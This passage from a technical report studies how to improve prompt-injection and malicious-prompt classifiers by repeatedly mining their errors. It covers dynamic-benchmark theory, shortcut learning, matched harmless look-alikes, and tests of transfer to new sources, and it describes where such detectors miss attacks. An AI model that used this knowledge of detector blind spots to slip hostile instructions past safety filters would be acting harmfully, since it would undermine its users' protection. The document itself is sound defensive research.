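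Some of the early gain may also come from a stricter threshold. Over ten rounds, the guard's missed attacks fell from 19.6% to 8.2%, while wrongly blocked harmless tasks rose from 3.6% to 7.5%. If the untrained guard had blocked every action it flagged, it would have missed 3.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 14.6% of harmless tasks. Applying that stricter rule to a random 36% of tasks would have wrongly blocked 7.5% of harmless tasks, the same as the trained guard, and missed 13.8% of attacks. About half of the improvement in missed attacks was therefore available without training. A developer who doesn't reset the threshold each round may credit mining with gains that came from a stricter threshold, then be disappointed when later rounds improve only the guard's ranking.

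#### The test runs out of errors

A classifier can keep improving after a test can no longer detect the improvement. If a classifier misses 0.5% of attacks, a test with 1,000 attacks contains about 5 misses. Even if retraining repaired all 5 and created no new ones, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06, so no improvement could be significant at the usual 5% level. Retraining would have to repair at least 6 misses, even with no new ones, so a test would need at least about 2,400 attacks to detect a fall in the miss rate from 0.5% to 0.25%.

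A test can also have few errors left that training could fix, even when the miss rate is still high. On an existing benchmark for policy violations, the guard in AgentPolicyForge missed 9.93% of violations both before and after training. When Shang and colleagues kept only the cases in which the input contained enough information to judge the action, the untrained guard missed 0.37% of violations. At least 96% of its misses on the full benchmark were therefore cases in which it lacked the necessary information, which more training examples would not supply.

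### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, but each leaves a different pattern in the measurements.

| Cause | What to measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors remain | Share of the remaining errors removed per round | Steady, while the gain in points shrinks |
| The search finds too little | Confirmed misses per 1,000 candidates | Falling, though each added miss still helps |
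| Candidates repeat | New families per 100 misses | Falling, even if the miss rate is steady |
| Label errors accumulate | Mined labels that reviewers reject without seeing the original label | Rising share |
| Old errors return | Repaired and new errors, text by text | Both numbers large |
| The test is saturated | Misses on the old test and on newly written attacks | Few on the old test, many on the new attacks |

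Two small experiments can help when the pattern is unclear. The developer can retrain the classifier on a random half of the latest mined texts. If it performs as well as it did with all of them, a larger search of the same kind will probably not help. The developer can also run the same generator, with the same budget, against the classifiers from before and after a round. If fewer attacks get past the newer classifier when both wrongly flag texts at the same rate, the round helped, even if the held-out test shows no change.

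### A theory of repeated mining

Some limits might remain even with perfect labels and an unlimited supply of errors. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, study this case mathematically. Their model works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on a starting distribution of texts, with an error rate of at most ε.
2. Collect its errors. The theory assumes that people can sample from all the texts it gets wrong, which is far more than any real search achieves.
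3. Mix the starting distribution with the errors of every classifier so far, in equal parts.
4. Train a new classifier on this mix, again with an error rate of at most ε, and return to step 2.

The final decision is a majority vote among all the classifiers. In the basic version, some classifier of the type in use could label every text correctly.

#### Three perfectly fitted classifiers

Suppose first that ε is zero, so each classifier makes no errors on its own training mix. It can still misclassify texts outside that mix. The second classifier's mix includes every text the first got wrong, so the second repeats none of those errors. Likewise, the third repeats no errors from the first two. At most one of the three therefore misclassifies any given text, and their majority vote is always correct.

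Shirali and colleagues prove that few classifiers in the sequence can be bad, but not that the latest one is good. For example, each classifier with an error rate above 5% reveals a new set of errors that covers more than 5% of all texts. That can happen at most 20 times, but it could happen in the last round.

#### The limit after three rounds

Real classifiers make some errors on their training data, so ε is above zero and the second classifier can repeat some of the first one's mistakes. Those mistakes make up half of its training mix, so if its overall error rate is ε, its error rate on that half is at most 2ε. The first classifier is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all texts, so both are wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of them.

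The third classifier's mix has three equal parts, which allows an error rate of up to 3ε on each. It therefore shares at most 3ε² with the first classifier. The second classifier's errors can cover 2ε of all texts, so the third shares at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second. The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which gives

$$\text{error of the vote} \le 2\varepsilon^2 + 3\varepsilon^2 + 6\varepsilon^2 = 11\varepsilon^2$$

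This bound is usually written O(ε²), meaning at most a constant times ε². It holds when the starting distribution matches the distribution of texts the classifier will face. Otherwise, the bound increases by 8εd, where d is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any pair of classifiers disagrees. With ε at 1% and d at 10%, the bound rises from 0.11% to 0.91%.

#### The floor

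More rounds cannot guarantee a much lower error rate than this. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any choice of weights for the mixes and votes, there is a case where the vote gets at least ε²/8 of texts wrong.

For example, suppose ε is 10% and there are 800 equally common kinds of text. Each classifier gets 20 kinds wrong, of which one is the same every time and 19 are new. The recurring kind makes up only 5% of each batch of collected errors, so the next classifier can get it wrong again, correct the other 19, and stay within the 10% error allowed on that batch. Any vote among the classifiers therefore also gets this kind wrong, and it makes up 1/800, or ε²/8, of all texts. After 20 rounds, the classifiers can start repeating earlier sets of errors without breaking the rules.

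The theorem shows that such a sequence can exist, but other sequences may do much better. It also allows the error to fall much further after round three, because the three-round guarantee is 88 times as high as the floor.

| Error allowed per classifier (ε) | Guarantee after three rounds (11ε²) | Worst-case floor (ε²/8) | Guarantee for the nested design (543ε³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.125% | 54% |
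| 5% | 2.75% | 0.031% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.00125% | 0.054% |

At 10%, the three-round guarantee is worse than the error rate of a single classifier, so it isn't useful. The theory is most informative about classifiers that already fit their training data well.

#### Noisy labels

A further theorem covers noisy texts, whose labels are effectively random, for example because annotators disagree about them. If 5% of texts are noisy and ε is 1%, the first classifier will be wrong on half of the noisy texts, or 2.5% of all texts, whatever it predicts. Its other errors will make up at most 1% of all texts, so noisy texts will account for at least 71% of the errors collected. After the developer mixes these errors equally with the starting distribution, noisy texts will make up at least 38% of the next training mix, up from 5%.

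Shirali and colleagues prove that noisy texts remain a substantial share of the mix for a number of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by ε. The problem therefore lasts longer for a better classifier, which has a smaller ε. The cause is the same as in the earlier calculation of label errors among mined texts, but here the noisy share is high after a single round.

#### More complicated designs

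A nested design can go below the ε² limit. The developer runs the same three rounds and treats the resulting vote as one classifier. They then add that vote's errors to the starting mix for another three rounds, and add the errors of both votes to the mix for a final three. The final label is the majority of the three votes. This takes nine classifiers and gives an error of O(ε³), which the proof bounds at 543ε³. That guarantee is better than the simpler design's only when ε is below about 2%. In the worst case, the error is at least ε³/2, so adding a layer does not square the error again.

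Boosting offers another way past the floor. The designs above assign weights to whole batches of errors, while boosting assigns a weight to every text and raises it each time the combined classifier gets the text wrong. In the example with 800 kinds of text, the weight of the recurring kind would grow until some classifier had to learn it. After t rounds, the error of the combined classifier is at most

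$$e^{-(1-2\varepsilon)^2t/2}$$

With ε at 5%, that is 1.7% after ten rounds and 0.03% after twenty. Shirali and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires a weight for every possible text. A developer can calculate weights for a fixed candidate pool, but the guarantee then covers only that pool. Boosting also keeps raising the weights of mislabelled texts, so it is risky for mined data.

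### Does the floor appear in practice?

Shirali and colleagues simulated the basic procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. On each dataset, they trained a network and kept only the examples it classified correctly, so they knew a perfect solution existed. They ran the procedure from different random parameters, 100 times on the images and 50 times on the sentence pairs. The average error of the vote stayed above zero even after 20 or more rounds.

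The runs that ended badly tended to resemble the worst case in the proof. Shirali and colleagues took the errors that two classifiers shared and measured how many the vote also made. On the images, this measure at round 4 correlated at 0.46 with the vote's error at round 25. On the sentences, the measure at round 6 correlated at 0.68 with the final error. The vote's own error at those rounds did not significantly predict the final error. Errors that successive classifiers share may therefore be a better early warning than accuracy, although these correlations leave most of the variation unexplained.

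The simulations used networks that are tiny by current standards, with about 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and measured error on the training examples. They show that small networks can stop improving on a fixed dataset. A large language model would probably fit the mix much better, which would lower ε and therefore the floor.

The theory is compatible with the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw over 20 rounds of human writing. The floor is only a worst case, and it is low. If ε were 15.6%, the error rate of Wallace's best model on its main test, the floor would be about 0.3%. The theory also assumes unlimited data in every round. Wallace's workers produced about 350 usable examples per round for the updated model, so later rounds could help simply by adding examples that covered more of the task. Finally, the theory concerns a vote among all the classifiers, whereas Wallace and colleagues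 tested single models, each trained on all the data collected up to a given round.

Gains diminished in their experiment too. They stopped after 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation sets was starting to level off.

### When to stop

A fixed number of rounds is a poor stopping rule. In HASTE, plain generation helped only after round 5, and Wallace's adversarial data outperformed ordinary data only after round 4. In AgentPolicyForge, stopping after two rounds without a new strategy would have ended the search in round 2, before it found any of its seven new strategies.

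With a frozen classifier, the developer can stop searching once few new misses belong to new families, for instance when the Good–Turing estimate falls below 5%. The developer then retrains the classifier and searches again. If the same families keep appearing after retraining, the generator may need new seed attacks or a different model, or the classifier may need information it does not currently receive.

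Before testing a retrained classifier, it helps to decide on the smallest improvement that would justify another round. Suppose this minimum is a fall of 0.2 points in the miss rate. If the measured gain is 0.05 points with a margin of error of 0.1, a worthwhile gain is unlikely, and a second result like it is a good reason to stop. If the margin is 0.5, the test is too small to support any decision, and the money for the next round would be better spent on a larger test. Each comparison should use thresholds that flag the same share of ordinary traffic.

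The value of a round also depends on how many attacks the filter receives. Suppose a round costs $2,000 and lowers the miss rate from 0.5% to 0.4%. A service that receives 10,000 attacks a month would stop 10 more each month, and one that receives a million would stop 1,000 more. The smaller service might do better to spend the money on reducing the number of texts it wrongly flags.

These decisions should rely on a validation set, because checking the held-out test after every round gradually makes it part of the training process. The same validation set can show which classifier to keep, which is not always the latest one. Shang and colleagues found that their guard did not improve in every round, and that the round with the fewest missed attacks could differ from the round with the fewest wrongly blocked tasks. A vote among three classifiers is another option, but it roughly triples the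 computation needed to check each text.

A developer who stops mining can still run a small search every month with a fixed budget, using new attack reports and a few hours of human effort. They can resume full rounds when the number of clear, correctly labelled misses rises again.

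## Do the gains reach texts unlike those that were mined?

Training on new examples usually reduces errors on similar texts, but the improvement often shrinks or disappears on texts from another source. In the experiments with human adversaries, Wallace's models did not improve on two outside tests, and Kaushik's RoBERTa model did worse on other datasets after training on successful attacks. HASTE did not test whether gains transfer to other sources, because its held-out attacks came from the same collection as its seed attacks.

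For detectors of malicious prompts, the best evidence comes from researchers who added harmless look-alikes to the training data to reduce false positives. They wrote or constructed these examples instead of selecting them by the classifier's score, so their experiments don't test mining directly. But the experiments show what a classifier learns from a narrow set of new examples, and mined attacks can be just as narrow.

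### Learning style instead of substance

Suppose one language model wrote all the attacks found in a round of mining. The attacks share a harmful intent, a greeting, a typical length and a stock phrase. The classifier can't learn from these examples alone which of the four features makes a text malicious.

A simple linear classifier shows the problem. Its logit is z = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is 1 if a text has feature j and 0 if not. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for each weight is

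$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p-y)\,x_j$$

Features that always occur together therefore get identical updates. Suppose b is −4, all four weights start at 0, and training raises the logit of the mined attacks to 4 without changing b. Each weight ends up at 2, and the mined attacks score 0.98. But the classifier wrongly flags a harmless text with the greeting, length and phrase, which has a logit of −4 + 6 = 2 (a score of 0.88), and misses an attack with none of them, which has a logit of −2 (a score of 0.12).

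Adding harmless texts in the same style would help, because their gradient lowers the three style weights without changing the weight for harmful intent. The calculation is less simple for a neural network, which learns its own features, but the examples are just as ambiguous.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much detectors of malicious prompts depend on familiar sources. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activations, and the prompts came from 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC (the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt) was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. With three other models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

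A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time. The dataset could serve as a shortcut to the label, because 11 of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since there was also a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets with both classes. Some of the held-out attacks may also have been of unfamiliar types. Changing the weights of the training examples did not close the gap. Mining could have the same problem, since selecting errors from familiar sources also leaves out unfamiliar ones.

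Classifiers can also use single words as shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes detectors that flag harmless prompts because they contain words such as "ignore", and introduces NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. In tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety classifier Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three.

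A model can also master new examples without learning the rule behind them. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to compare numbers in pairs of sentences, such as recognising that "more than 7 years" implies "more than 2 years". After training on numbers from 30 to 49, BERT did well on other sentences with numbers in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples. The researchers also taught BERT a grammatical rule, which it applied successfully to verbs not in the training examples. Transfer thus depends on both the rule and how the new texts differ from the training examples, so success with one kind of difference is weak evidence of success with another.

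### Curated prompts and public prompts

Shire and Kim designed PIDS-Bench to test whether a detector's errors on harmless prompts depend on where the prompts come from. The benchmark includes 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour. Of these, 600 are curated and written to resemble attacks, in eight families such as security education and fiction. The other 872 come from three public collections of instructions and conversations, and were selected by a topic filter that didn't use any detector's scores. In a check of 200 prompts, the first author confirmed 197 as harmless, and a second annotator who had not seen those labels disagreed on one. Label errors are therefore too rare to explain the results.

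Shire and Kim trained detectors based on DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT on about 27,000 prompts, then trained new copies with 419 additional harmless prompts chosen for their security vocabulary. None of the 419 appeared in the test. The table shows averages over five random seeds, with error rates measured at a threshold of 0.5. The specialised fields are medicine, law, finance and computer code.

| Measure | DeBERTa, original | DeBERTa, with 419 prompts | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, with 419 prompts |
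|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts wrongly flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public prompts wrongly flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| Both groups combined | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |
| F1 on the ordinary test | 98.8% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| F1 in specialised fields | 96.0% | 94.7% | 88.9% | 86.2% |

The additional prompts almost eliminated errors on the curated test, but for DeBERTa they made no detectable difference on the public prompts. A developer who saw only the combined rate would conclude that the additional prompts had halved the problem. F1 in specialised fields fell slightly for both detectors. Each drop is only a little larger than the standard deviation between training runs, so the decline is uncertain.

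Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 additional prompts of the same kind, and the error rate on public prompts did not change systematically.

Raising the threshold would not have fixed the errors either. In one run of the original DeBERTa detector, 32.1% of the 1,472 harmless prompts scored at least 0.9. Mining could easily have found errors with such high scores if the candidate pool had included similar public prompts. The problem in this experiment was therefore the choice of examples, and the result doesn't show that examples selected by score would also have failed.

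The public prompts were difficult partly because of their form. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 59.1% of those that told the model to play a role, imagine a situation or run a command, but only 24.7% of the rest. Their source also mattered, even after Shire and Kim controlled for form. The error rate was 37.0% on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 4.7% on prompts from Dolly, a public set of instructions.

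The way Shire and Kim prepared the training data may have contributed. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten the harmless training prompts taken from public collections, while the LMSYS test prompts kept their original wording, so DeBERTa may have learned to associate GPT-4o-mini's phrasing with harmless text. Shire and Kim did not test this explanation or try additional prompts that matched the public collections. An informative next experiment would be to mine two of the collections and test on the third.

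The results may not apply to every detector. A published detector from Protect AI wrongly flagged 41.0% of the curated prompts but 8.3% of the public ones, so curated examples might address a larger share of its errors.

### Matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath studied probes, the kind of classifier Fomin used. Their probes look for injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in the emails, files or other data that an AI agent reads. They tried to remove shortcuts by adding matched negatives, harmless examples that share everything with an attack except the malicious request.

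Researchers usually train such a probe only on runs in which an attack occurs. The moment the agent reads the injection is a positive example, and the other moments are negatives. Attacks then differ from harmless examples in text length and position in the conversation. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on only seven numbers describing position and length, and it reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the usual test. A high score on that test is therefore no evidence that a probe recognises injections.

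They mainly added two kinds of matched negative. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice, such as one about a rescheduled meeting. They also added other moments from runs without attacks, and plain-text attacks so that formatting alone would not predict the label.

They tested six language models in four simulated applications, including banking and email. To measure performance on new applications, they trained on two and tested on the other two. The table compares the same type of classifier with and without the additional data. The figures are medians over the six models, and the error rates use a threshold of 0.5.

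| Measure | Familiar applications, usual data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, usual data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| AUC, attacks against clean twins | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

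The probes became much better at telling attacks from harmless text in familiar applications. AUC hardly changed in new applications, and much of the apparent improvement there seems to come from lower scores for both attacks and harmless text.

The medians hide large differences between models, so a gain with one model may not carry over to another. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 5% of clean twins in new applications, matched data raised detection from 49% to 82% with Gemma-4-31B but lowered it from 62% to 54% with Nemotron-Nano-9B.

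Closely matched harmless data helped more than other harmless data. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other positions cut it to 45%.

All the look-alikes in training used the same attack template, so even with matched examples the probes learned something specific to that format. For harmless notices that Kale and Vishwanath put into two other templates, the share flagged in familiar applications fell from 92% to 49%, compared with 95% to 11% for the template used in training. The probes transferred better than DeBERTa did in PIDS-Bench, but the remaining errors would still make a filter annoying to use. The obvious remedy is to build look-alikes in every known template.

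#### What a matched pair teaches

A classifier trained on matched pairs learns whatever differs between the two texts in each pair, which may not be what the developer intended. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained BERT to detect sexism. In one version, half of the non-sexist training posts were sexist posts that people had edited to be harmless. On new posts containing gendered words, this version missed 33% of sexist posts, while the version trained without edited posts missed 64%. But it also wrongly flagged 37% of harmless posts, up from 16%.

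The additional harmless examples increased false alarms. Sen and colleagues suggest this happened because many edits changed the gendered words themselves, so the classifier learned to treat those words as signs of sexism. A developer who makes attacks harmless by deleting "password" could cause the same problem in a prompt filter. To avoid this, some pairs should keep the suspicious word and change only what the writer wants done. In the hate-speech part of the study, mixing different kinds of edit reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

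*HaloGuard 1.0* takes several precautions against this kind of shortcut. It gives the harmless counterparts of harmful texts realistic settings, such as journalism or medicine. It also models the style of generated prompts on real text, because language models tend to write prompts that are too clean and uniform. It includes harmful and harmless texts in each of 46 languages, so that an unfamiliar language is not itself a sign of an attack. The smaller of its filters wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts on seven benchmarks. That result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much each precaution contributed.

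### Harmless look-alikes in an email detector

Hashmi and colleagues added harmless prompts from NotInject to their text detector's training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on held-out NotInject prompts but slightly lowered F1 on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents and emails. AUC on BIPIA rose from 0.899 to 0.904, so the detector still ranked those texts at least as well, and a different threshold might recover the lost F1. The added prompts and the held-out prompts came from the same dataset, so the fall in false alarms is evidence only for prompts like those in NotInject.

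Hashmi and colleagues also tested look-alikes in a larger system that combines a text detector with checks on whether an email asks the assistant to do something the user did not request. Without NotInject in training, the system wrongly flagged 6 of 113 held-out NotInject prompts and had an average F1 of 0.038 over five benchmarks. With NotInject, it flagged none of those prompts and its average F1 rose to 0.451.

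The threshold probably explains much of that increase. Hashmi and colleagues set it to keep false alarms on NotInject low. If the system gives harmless look-alikes high scores, the threshold has to be even higher, and most attacks score below it. Training on look-alikes lowers their scores, so the developer can use a lower threshold that catches more attacks.

This did not make the system reliable against attacks from a new source. With the strict threshold, the version with the highest average F1 caught only 2.3% of 1,272 attacks in a dataset from NVIDIA. Another version with a looser threshold caught all of them but wrongly flagged 27.7% of NotInject prompts. A classifier can therefore raise fewer false alarms on one set of look-alikes while missing almost all unfamiliar attacks.

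New attacks from the same contest were difficult too. Hashmi and colleagues used emails from a two-phase contest to predict which attacks would make an assistant use a tool, such as sending an email. F1 was 0.527 when they split the emails at random, but 0.077 when they trained on the earlier phase and tested on the later one. Even the best possible threshold for the later phase raised F1 to only 0.137. Successful attempts were about half as common in that phase, which lowers F1 somewhat but probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

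### How to test transfer

A developer can measure transfer by setting aside whole sources before mining. With five sources, they would mine four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each source had been the test source. Each round needs two classifiers, one trained with mined examples and the other with the same number of randomly chosen examples of the same classes from the same four sources. The difference between their scores on the test source is the gain from mining that transfers.

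Separate sources can still contain the same kinds of attack, so the developer should also reserve whole families of attack for testing, such as encoded attacks or instructions hidden in code, and keep them out of mining, generation and threshold selection. Some test texts should come from people or from a language model that didn't generate the training texts, because using the same model for both can make the test too easy. In PIDS-Bench, a classifier based on word counts had an F1 of 99.6% on texts derived from GPT-4o-mini templates and 94.7% on texts from other sources.

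The test should measure both kinds of error in familiar and unfamiliar styles:

| Test texts | What a high error rate suggests |
|---|---|
| Attacks from new sources or families | The classifier relies on features of the mined attacks |
| Harmless texts in the style of the mined attacks | It treats that style as malicious |
| Harmless look-alikes from new sources | Its knowledge of harmless look-alikes is too narrow |
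| Ordinary attacks and harmless texts from familiar sources | It has forgotten cases it used to handle |

The developer should choose the threshold before the test and use it for every test set. The method of choosing it can reverse a result. In new applications, matched data helped Kale and Vishwanath's probes catch a larger share of successful attacks when the threshold was set on ordinary data from the training applications. When it was set on ordinary data from the new applications, matched data lowered that share from 82% to 74%. The developer should test with the method they will use in practice and also report AUC.

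Repeated training runs are needed because even a large test set does not measure variation between runs. With the 419 additional prompts, DistilBERT's error rate on public prompts fell by 7.1 points. Shire and Kim resampled the test prompts and got a 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points, which excludes zero, but the change varied so much between the five seeds that a paired test gave p = 0.13. The two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by rank, needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, so five seeds are too few for it.

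The developer should report results for each source separately, since an average would have hidden the gap between 37.0% on LMSYS and 4.7% on Dolly. If results vary this much, the developer will usually learn more by adding another source than by adding prompts from a source already in the test. A retrained classifier that is robust to mined examples may still fail against attackers who adapt, so it also needs a test against people or programs that can see its decisions and revise their attacks.
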